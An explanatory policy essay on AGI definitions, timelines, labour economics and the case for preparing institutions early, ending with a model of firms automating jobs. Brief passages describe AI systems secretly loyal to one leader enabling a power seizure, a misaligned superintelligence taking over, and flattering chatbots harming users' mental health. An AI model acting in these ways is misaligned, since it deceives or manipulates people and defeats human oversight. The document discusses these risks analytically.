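# Preparing institutions for the ethical, economic and social consequences of AGI

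## AGI and the consequences to be anticipated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of what the human mind does, rather than one job such as translating text or predicting the shape of proteins. The leading AI companies say they aim to build it. If they succeed, machines could do much of the work that people now do for pay. Most households live on that pay, governments tax it, and many pensions depend on a record of paid work. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore begun to ask what the consequences would be and how institutions should prepare.

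### What counts as AGI

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the policy research organisation RAND Europe, defines AGI as AI that does at least as well as people at "most economically useful cognitive work". A system could meet this definition even if people remained better at some cognitive tasks. The definition excludes physical work, such as bricklaying and the physical half of nursing. It also ties AGI to jobs and customers, so an exam score cannot establish whether a system qualifies.

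OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a more demanding definition than RAND Europe. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which, as Negele and colleagues point out, arguably includes most physical labour. If software could handle nearly every office job while robots still failed at plumbing and elder care, AGI would have arrived by RAND Europe's definition but not by OpenAI's. Office workers would face the same problems under either definition.

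*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a third definition, based on cognitive ability rather than economic effects. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test gives equal weight to ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have come out since, but the scores still show how much this definition differs from the economic one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not predict automation. A system could fail the test and still take over a good deal of bookkeeping, which does not require some of the tested abilities,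 such as keeping a musical beat. It could also pass and lack the specialised know-how that a particular job needs.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he or she checked the claim against the main families of AGI definition. It held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychological tests and under definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions the answer remained open, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is closer to a worked argument than a measurement. Still, whoever does the scoring, economic definitions do seem to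 require testing systems on real jobs.

What AI can do in late 2026 is impressive but uneven. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2024 the leading models could complete tasks of about 4 minutes roughly half the time, and by February 2026 they could do the same for tasks of 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a UK government planning document. These figures cover only software, and few employers would accept that success rate from staff. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million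 lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians put it through several checking programs. Use of AI has also grown fast. ChatGPT alone had about 200 million weekly users in the middle of 2024 and some 800 million in late 2025, according to *AI Scenarios 2030*.

UK officials tell policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold, because nobody agrees where it lies and AI could transform society well before reaching it. The second reason is stronger. A better definition might settle the disagreement, but it would not help a trainee accountant whose firm stops hiring because of software that falls short of AGI. Governments can also change labels by decree. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that "Super Intelligence" has been the US government's preferred term for AI since September 2026.

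### Three stages, and one lawyer

Much of the quarrel over when AGI will come is a quarrel about different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND in the United States, separate three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** the ability is part of widely used products and ways of working.
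- **Transformation:** productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states begin to change measurably and at scale.

A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

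Take a lawyer who drafts and negotiates commercial contracts. The capability stage arrives on the day that some model, in some developer's internal tests, does this as well as she does. Her working life does not change at all, and she may not hear about it for months. (AI systems can already pass professional law exams, which is a much smaller thing than doing her job.)

Deployment takes longer, for reasons the economist Anton Korinek sets out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Firms need time to buy and install the systems, and clients have long relationships with people they know. Nobody has written down which clauses a client will never accept, so a machine has to learn that through practice. Some clients will not trust a machine, and the law reserves many legal services for human lawyers. Korinek expects professionals in this position to become a "human veneer",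 passing on advice that a machine has produced. Something like an early version of deployment is visible in policy research. Language models drafted most of the text of RAND's forecasting review. The human authors supplied the outline and the judgement, and removed errors, including citations to papers that did not exist.

Transformation of the legal profession would show up in aggregate figures: fewer trainees, lower fees, fewer law school applicants and less income tax from a well-paid group. An individual lawyer might keep her job throughout. But even in the mildest of the UK government's scenarios for 2030, AI cuts into the most junior roles, so the people who would have succeeded her could be the first to lose out.

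No one knows how long the gaps will last. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues compare the two to warn against assuming that old delays will hold, and they add that very capable systems might help with their own deployment. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing up for a website is adoption, while the electricity figure measures how long output took to rise after adoption. ChatGPT's speed is good evidence that the gap between capability and deployment can be short, but weak evidence about how long output takes to rise after deployment.

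The stages also call for different kinds of attention. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what a model can do, because one that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no one sells it. They think policies for work and education can follow what happens in the economy.

### Economic, social and ethical consequences

The economic consequences begin with wages, and Korinek explains the mechanism with two short equations. In an industrial economy, output is

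$$Y = A\,F(K, L)$$

where $A$ is technology, $K$ is capital such as buildings and machines, and $L$ is labour. People can build more capital but cannot quickly produce more workers. Labour was therefore the scarce ingredient, and wages rose along with output, which has grown about twentyfold in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. With AGI and equally capable robots, the equation becomes

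$$Y = A\,F(K, L + M)$$

where $M$ stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. Because $L$ and $M$ are simply added together, an employer can always swap one for the other, and $M$ can keep growing. A worker then cannot charge much more than the machine that does the same job, and machines get cheaper.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Korinek's AGI can perform *any* intellectual task, and he assumes that robots follow soon after. Under RAND Europe's definition, AGI can perform "most" tasks, which leaves some to people. Automation then pushes wages down, while the growing stock of capital pushes them up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages could rise or fall. Korinek thinks they can still fall if automation moves fast enough, even if it never becomes complete.

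Lower wages would reduce revenue from taxes on work just as more people needed support. Income would shift towards the owners of computing power, models and data.

The most direct social consequence is for education. If skills stop earning a premium, a degree loses much of its value as an investment, though Korinek expects schooling to keep its value for citizenship. UK officials list far broader access to efficient public services among the possible gains. They also worry about trust, because convincing fake media can make people doubt true reports as well as believe false ones. Large economic displacements have often led to political unrest and authoritarian movements. Negele and colleagues describe a less familiar danger. Seizing power by force has normally required other people's cooperation, and AI systems secretly loyal to one leader could remove that obstacle. They acknowledge that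 the case for this is so far mostly theoretical.

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, ethical questions would remain, including what people owe each other when work is scarce. Benefits and pensions mostly depend on past work, which looks like an odd basis for a claim on others if there is no work to be had. Korinek argues that a small slice of the extra output could compensate those who lose, so that nobody ends up worse off. Economic modelling cannot determine whether they deserve more than that. The problem is harder across borders because no established institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale.

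Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when rules and contracts that mention AGI take effect, and some of the current definitions come from companies with a financial stake in how AGI is defined.

AGI could also erode human agency, meaning people's ability to make the decisions that shape their lives. In the most extreme UK scenario, people still sign off on important choices but "almost always rubber-stamp" recommendations they struggle to understand. Some researchers call this kind of slow loss of agency gradual disempowerment. Because nobody seizes power, it is hard to say when people should have objected.

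Korinek's paper ends with eight challenges for policy, and they make a useful checklist. The right-hand column sorts them roughly by kind.

| Korinek's challenge (2024) | What AGI could upset | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality and income distribution | Social insurance that depends on having a job | Economic, ethical |
| Education and skills | The market value of what schools and universities teach | Social |
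| Social and political stability | Security, sense of purpose and faith in democracy among people who lose work | Social |
| Macroeconomic policy | Taxes on labour, and the link between unemployment and inflation that guides central banks | Economic |
| Antitrust and market regulation | Competition, if only a few companies can afford to build AGI | Economic |
| Intellectual property | Patent and copyright rules that assume human inventors and authors | Economic |
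| Environment | Energy use and emissions, though AI may also speed up cleaner technology | Economic, ethical |
| Global AI governance | The balance between countries that have AGI and those that do not, and who pays for safety | Social, ethical |

Korinek wrote this in September 2024 and cited AI that solved problems at the silver-medal standard of a school mathematics olympiad as a notable recent advance. The list has dated less than that example, partly because he chose challenges that he thought would matter even without full AGI. It is still an economist's list, with no separate entries for public services or human agency.

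### Uncertainty, and what to do with it

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk, because it can estimate from its records roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. According to the Government Office for Science, collecting more data does not resolve this uncertainty.

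Time does settle some disagreements about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven celebrated problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81 per cent, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, settled that disagreement the following year, some fourteen years early. The effects of such abilities on wages, schools or elections are a different sort of question, because experts don't even share a list of possible answers.

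Predicting, anticipating and preparing are easy to confuse. To *predict* is to say what will happen by a certain date, or how likely it is. To *anticipate* is to work out, without setting a date, what could happen and what each possibility would require of, say, a tax office or a hospital. To *prepare* is to pass laws, spend money and train people before the need arises. Defence planners write plans for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI in the same way, and to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Negele and colleagues take a similar approach. They find it plausible that AGI will come between 2030 and 2040 or sooner, decline to call it likely by any date, and use its early arrival as a working scenario.

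Someone who distrusts every forecast can still anticipate possible consequences of AGI, since thinking them through takes little effort. Preparing for them takes much more effort, which can go to the wrong thing, so preparation needs a separate justification.

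## The case for preparing before the evidence is in

The argument for preparing early is about timing. It does not require anyone to know when AGI will arrive, or to think it likely soon. It has four premises:

1. AGI could have very large consequences.
2. Those consequences could arrive faster than institutions adapt.
3. Some useful measures take years to build, or work only if people take them before a window closes.
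4. Preparing needlessly costs less than being unprepared.

If all four premises hold, some preparation should start now, while the evidence is still thin. How much should start now is a separate question, because the third and fourth premises are true of only some measures.

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the first premise, which requires only that large consequences be possible. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional, and even it compares AI to electricity and the internet. The main disagreements start with how quickly those consequences would arrive.

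### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, defend the second premise by comparing growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the mental work AI systems can supply grows more than twentyfold a year, because developers keep adding computing power and using it more efficiently. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a tiny share of the world's research. Once AI's share rivals the human one, total research effort starts to grow at closer to AI's rate, and technology advances faster. They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think such an "intelligence explosion" is more likely than not this century and could easily start in the next ten years.

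To convey what this would be like, they squeeze the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. (His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have carried far more risk.)

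If AGI sped up technology, people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual pace. It would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its old speed. Official procedures would not get faster either. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice.

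The weakest step in the argument is from AI's mental work to new technology. Research also needs laboratories, patients and time. The twentyfold figure, from early 2025, measures computing and efficiency rather than discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this objection, and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development, which must wait for experiments.

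### Slow diffusion, and what happened to programmers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In their account, someone first has to turn an AI method into a product, then people have to learn to use it and organisations have to change around it. Each step can only happen so fast, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on the later ones. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

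They also distrust adoption figures. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

Those numbers are getting old. Two studies from 2026 offer a better test, because programmers took up AI early and used it heavily.

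*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using AI and kept rising with practice, to about one and a half times the old level under the study's strictest controls. The gain barely appeared in the company's older code. The company put no limit on AI use and developers chose when to start, so He and colleagues treat the result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

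In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond coding, to the release and use of software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub across three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Coding activity rose by 40 per cent with the first generation, 140 per cent with the first two and 180 per cent with all three. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, developers started only about 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage.

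They explain the gap with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. A standard formula shows what it implies. Let $a$ be AI's contribution and $h$ the human one, each starting at 1:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponents give an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are assumed for illustration. If $a$ rises by 180 per cent and $h$ doesn't change, output rises by 24 per cent. Even if $a$ rises without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent, because someone has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

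So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the ceiling lasts only as long as people remain necessary. Korinek's equation for a world with AGI, in which an employer can always replace a worker with a machine, has no such ceiling. Human review also weakened at the company He and colleagues studied. As AI-written code piled up, the load on each reviewer doubled. Within months, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the weaker review may have done the company little harm.

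Other companies are also struggling to keep up with code review. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code did not report that keeping up was easier. One company, StrongDM, instructs its coding agents that humans must not review the code.

Software is an easy case for adoption because programs take little effort to test and the law rarely requires a human programmer, as it may require a human lawyer. The two studies support the claim that diffusion is slow now, but they give much less reason to expect decades of delay, since one company doubled its chosen measure of output in ten months.

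*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not mean AI will keep behaving like past technologies. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was telling machine-learning researchers to take self-improvement seriously, though he still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

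Slow diffusion does not delay harm from misuse, such as cyberattacks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The second premise is therefore strongest for misuse and weaker for jobs.

### Lead time and warning time

A fast-moving harm does not by itself require early action. If a government could pass a good law in a week, it could afford to wait for nearly all the evidence. What matters is a comparison of two periods. *Lead time* is the time needed to build a law, programme or capability before it works. *Warning time* is the time between the first clear sign of a harm and the harm itself. Early action is necessary when

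$$\text{lead time} > \text{warning time}$$

and the difference is how long people go without protection if the work starts only at the first clear sign.

The figures in this example about unemployment insurance are invented. Suppose a country's system runs on old software and excludes many people with irregular work. The lead time for replacing it is five years: one to legislate, three to build and one to test. Suppose too that the first clear sign of trouble, a sustained rise in claims from office workers, comes two years before claims overwhelm the old system.

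- The sign appears in January 2030 and the old system fails in January 2032.
- If work starts at the sign, the new system opens in January 2035, three years late.
- To open on time, work has to start in January 2027, three years before the sign.

Starting the whole project in 2027 is not the only remedy. The government could pass the law and finish the design in advance, which might take two years off the remaining work. Better statistics might reveal the trouble a year earlier. Together these would close the three-year gap without anyone having to build the system on a hunch. (Agreeing in advance which figures should set off the building is a subject of its own.)

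The example also shows how preparation can fail. If claims overwhelmed the system in 2029, a project begun in 2027 would still finish three years too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. They see this as a reason to start at once and to favour measures that can be finished quickly.

Seen this way, the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about warning time. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, the first signs will come long before the worst of the harm, and the government in the example can wait for them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how slowly institutions change, citing air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. If reforms take that long, lead times are long too. Slow change can therefore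 leave the gap between warning time and lead time about the same, unless it affects businesses more than governments.

### Problems that later AI may come too late to solve

Someone who expects very capable AI might instead conclude that we should leave the hard problems to it. The usual argument is that only alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, deserves attention now. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, turns out misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it turns out aligned, it can solve the other problems better than anyone could today.

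MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why the argument for leaving work to future AI often fails. They accept it in some cases, such as drug discovery, where there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find in bulk.

Some problems will arise before superintelligence is available to help solve them. A leader could use moderately capable AI to seize power and would then control the later superintelligence, so others could not use it to undo the coup. AI might also damage public debate before it could help to repair it.

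Some decisions are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules written for today's satellites could end up governing asteroid mining by robots. This difficulty of reversal is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change.

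Human delays also persist. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need years of training. Politicians and chief executives serve terms of several years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins may remain in charge throughout it.

One reason to prepare early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because afterwards the winner has no reason to sign. In principle, the United States and China could each promise now that, if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20 per cent of the gains is worth the same on average as a one-in-five chance of all of them, but a country that dislikes gambling with its future would prefer the guaranteed share.

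By the same logic, though, the winner would have little reason to keep an earlier promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI might help. Until someone shows how, the bargain is a weaker argument for early action than the fact that treaties and training take time.

Early work can also help governments get more from AI later. Civil servants in sensitive posts often cannot use the best models available to the public. Governments could change their purchasing and security rules and train staff now, so that officials do not have to learn the tools during a crisis.

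### The price of preparing for nothing

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the fourth premise by comparing preparation to home insurance, which it is too late to buy once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. They add that much of the preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. The comparison makes their case look slightly stronger than it is, because fire insurers can use past records to set a fair premium, and no such records exist for AGI.

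A simple inequality shows how far one can get without them. Let $C$ be the cost of a measure, $B$ what it is worth even if AGI never comes, and $D$ the further loss it prevents if AGI does come. The measure is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that AGI arrives in time to matter satisfies

$$p > \frac{C - B}{D}$$

The invented unemployment system might cost £3 billion, save £2 billion through fewer errors and better service in ordinary recessions, and prevent a further £10 billion of hardship in an AGI-driven slump. It would then be worth building if $p$ exceeds 10 per cent. People who cannot agree on a probability might still agree that it is above 10 per cent. If the system were useful only for AGI, $B$ would be zero and the threshold would be 30 per cent. If $B$ is at least as large as $C$, the measure is worth having regardless of what anyone believes about AGI.

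Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against the view that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will only have acquired its experts and testing facilities early, and they are useful anyway.

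Preparing for speculative scenarios, however, takes money and staff away from present problems. Badly designed rules burden start-ups more than large companies that can afford lawyers. They can also hold back open-source developers and people who use AI for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because of them. These costs belong in $C$ in the inequality, but they are easy to leave out. If the true value of $C$ in the example were £6 billion, the threshold would rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

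A second problem with the asymmetry is that anyone can justify almost any expense by making $D$ large enough, since even a tiny probability of catastrophe then outweighs an ordinary budget. Sarma and colleagues warn against taking the argument to that extreme. They propose sorting policies by how much they depend on a guess about timelines.

| Measure | When it makes sense | Cost of a wrong guess |
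|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, capacity to test AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | On any timeline | Little, beyond spending the money early |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Only if AGI is close | Burdens on small companies, lost research, weaker defences |
| Waiting to see before helping workers adjust | Only if AGI is distant | Workers without protection while programmes take shape |

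The last row needs careful reading because Sarma and colleagues also say that economic policies can respond to observed effects. They reconcile this with early preparation by distinguishing between a benefit and the system that delivers it. A government can wait for job losses before paying out more, but it must start earlier on finding room in the budget, expanding retraining and making benefits portable between jobs, because these take years of legislative and administrative work.

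The fourth premise is true of the first row but doubtful for the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose measures of both kinds. Training officials to use AI is cheap and useful in any future. They also propose slowing an intelligence explosion through mandatory tests before release, which could be expensive if no explosion is coming and which they think would probably need international agreement to work at all.

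### Waiting for harm

Many people would rather see harm before making policy, and recent history offers good examples in their favor. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, fearing it would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use these cases to show the downside of acting on harms that are only expected.

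Predictions about AI's effects on society also have a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted in 2021 how AI would develop over the next five years. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. Many people had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but by 2025 this had not happened in the way they feared. Few foresaw that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health, so policymakers acting on the forecasts would have guarded against election manipulation instead.

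Waiting can also produce good rules. In 2010 share prices plunged in a "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. The response included new circuit breakers that pause trading, a fairly simple fix for a harm that markets could recover from. But waiting would work badly against an engineered pathogen, or against a leader who had already used AI to take control of the army.

How much justification an early action needs also depends on what it does. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially when they bypass normal lawmaking or fall on people who did not cause the harm. That standard is sensible for banning a model, but much too high for hiring engineers at a ministry or checking who orders synthetic DNA, since neither stops anyone from building AI.

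Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend a good deal of early action under the name of resilience, by which they mean steps people take before harm occurs to limit the damage. Their "no regret" policies, which they think would help whatever the future of AI, include more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger democratic institutions. Much of this matches the first row of the table. They disagree with those who fear superintelligence over measures such as encouraging open models, which could strengthen society's defences if AI is a normal technology but make AI harder to control if it is not.

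The most prominent critics of AGI alarm accept that some measures must come before the harm, but they reject using that argument to justify sweeping restrictions. Yet governments have not taken the milder route either. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action in the United States even on ideas that both camps support, such as transparency rules and outside audits of AI companies. They blame the government's many procedures and veto points, which make emergency powers tempting. A country that neglects resilience may end up with the heavy-handed measures these critics oppose.

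### Harms that are already here

Other critics object to the subject itself. Legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and work on superintelligence takes both away from problems such as fake videos and software that makes bad decisions about people. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and fixing it did not require a theory of AGI. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal research, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should not delay laws against present harms, including misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

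Preparing for AGI competes for attention with present problems, and advocates of preparation tend to overlook this competition. Some proposals would help no one today. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, want international rules for missions beyond the solar system. Even if those rules took few resources to establish, they would do nothing for a person whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a benefit.

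Other preparations help people now. Narayanan and Kapoor note that copywriters and translators have already lost a substantial number of jobs to AI. Many of them work freelance, and a better unemployment system like the one in the example would cover them this year as well as office workers in 2032. Regulators who can test a frontier model can also test the software a hospital is about to buy. Where two preparations look equally useful for AGI, the present-harms objection is a good reason to choose the one that helps people today.

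## Why government, industry and civil society would have to act together

A government could begin some of this preparation alone. It could pay for a new unemployment insurance system and hire engineers to test the AI that hospitals buy. But it would have to guess which jobs AI was about to change, because AI companies hold the best records of how people use their products. It might also be the last to learn that the new system was turning away people who qualified. For reasons like these, many proposals bring together government, industry and civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, charities and universities. Laid out step by step, the reasoning is:

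1. Companies hold the information about what AI can do and how people use it.
2. Governments hold the power to tax, spend and compel.
3. Civil society holds local knowledge and much of the public's trust.
4. None of them can do the work without the others.
5. If each acts separately, all of them can end up worse off.

Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to expect cooperation to help. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that sensible decisions made separately can do harm, and a mathematical model supports it.

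### What each side brings

Official statistics show little about how AI is changing work. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) is the interim report of a US task force run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness, and the chip maker NVIDIA. It explains that employment and productivity figures lag behind changes in hiring and in the skills employers want. Unofficial estimates of AI use also vary. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) cites a May working paper in which about 45 per cent of American workers used generative AI, and an August update from an adoption tracker that put the figure at 40.5 per cent. An AI company can count its own users, but it cannot see whether a user's colleague has lost her job. Her employer can. "Companies" in premise 1 therefore covers both those that develop AI and those that use it,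 because they hold different records.

Governments can compel action quickly but bluntly. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) recalls that in mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

The premise about civil society has the weakest support, at least where it concerns trust. Unions are the obvious groups to speak for workers. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) points out in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that they gave workers a voice in how employers used new technology in the past. But union membership in the United States is now at a historic low, so although a union seat on a commission is worth having, most American workers will not have elected the person who holds it.

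Taiwan offers better evidence. In 2014, when many citizens did not trust their government, protesters angry about a proposed trade deal with China occupied the legislature for three weeks. According to Weyl and colleagues, a community of civic-minded programmers called g0v helped to defuse the crisis. One of the tools involved, Pol.is, groups people by their opinions and identifies statements that win support across the groups. The government later built such methods into a new digital ministry.

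India's experience shows what can go wrong when the designers of a system do not hear from some of the people it affects. In the early 2000s more than half of Indians had no bank account, partly because they could not easily prove who they were. India Stack addressed this with a set of shared digital services that any government agency, bank or software developer could use. It included Aadhaar, a biometric identity for more than 1.3 billion people, and a system for instant free payments. Hundreds of millions of people gained access to financial services, and the state could pay benefits to them directly. But Weyl and colleagues add that when Aadhaar failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions, with low-caste, tribal and migrant communities hit hardest. A village charity would probably have noticed this before a ministry did, but its warnings would have helped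 only if someone in the ministry had been required to listen to them.

Weyl and colleagues lead a coalition that wants large investments of this kind, and all five of their historical precedents were at least partly successful. A fair test would also include joint efforts that failed. India Stack is still a useful example because the same system produced both the gains and the harm.

The SCSP–NVIDIA task force found in May that no type of institution could manage the transition alone. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, hosted by two Washington think tanks, calls AI "too consequential and too uncertain for any one organization to navigate alone". Both are joint bodies, so they were likely to reach this conclusion. Worker training is a better argument for acting together. SCSP argues that a company may hesitate to train people who can leave before the investment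 pays off. A government can pay for the training but doesn't know which skills employers will want in two years, and a college can teach the course but needs both the money and information about those skills.

But premise 4 is too strong if taken literally. A determined government can order companies to hand over payroll records, and it can fund colleges without a commission. It would probably do these things less well without help, and this weaker claim is easier to believe.

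### Ten firms and their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why a firm might keep sacking workers even after noticing that this would ruin its own market. Without that explanation, Premise 5 sounds odd, because a firm that noticed would presumably stop.

Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for one of the ten. Each firm can replace its workers with AI and save £5 million a year. The workers it lays off then spend £8 million less, so each of the ten firms loses £0.8 million. The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes, in millions of pounds.

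| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its workers** | 0 | −7.2 |
| **This firm automates** | +4.2 | −3 |

A firm that automates alone saves £5 million a year and loses £0.8 million in sales, a gain of £4.2 million. If the other nine firms have already automated, it loses £7.2 million in sales even if it doesn't automate, and automating cuts its overall loss to £3 million. Automating leaves the firm £4.2 million better off in either case, so all ten automate. Each ends up £3 million a year worse off than if none had, a combined loss of £30 million, and their former workers lose their wages as well.

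In the paper's notation, with $s$ for the saving, $\ell$ for the lost spending and $N$ for the number of firms, the trap exists when

$$\frac{\ell}{N} < s < \ell$$

Here that is 0.8 < 5 < 8. The left-hand inequality means that each firm wants to automate, and the right-hand one means that the firms would jointly prefer not to. The lost spending has a formula of its own:

$$\ell = \lambda\,(1-\eta)\,w$$

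where $w$ is the pay of the displaced workers, $\eta$ the share of it that they recover through new jobs or benefits, and $\lambda$ the share of their income that they spend on these firms' products. A wage bill of £20 million, a fifth of it recovered and half of income spent on the ten firms' products gives $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 8$. The AI would cost each firm £15 million, which leaves the saving of 5.

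The firms could agree not to automate. Suppose seven promise to keep their workers and the other three automate. Each of the seven loses 2.4, which is better than losing 3. But any of them could gain 4.2 by breaking the promise, and its rivals would struggle to see how much of its work AI was doing. If only six firms join, each loses 3.2, so the pact isn't worth signing.

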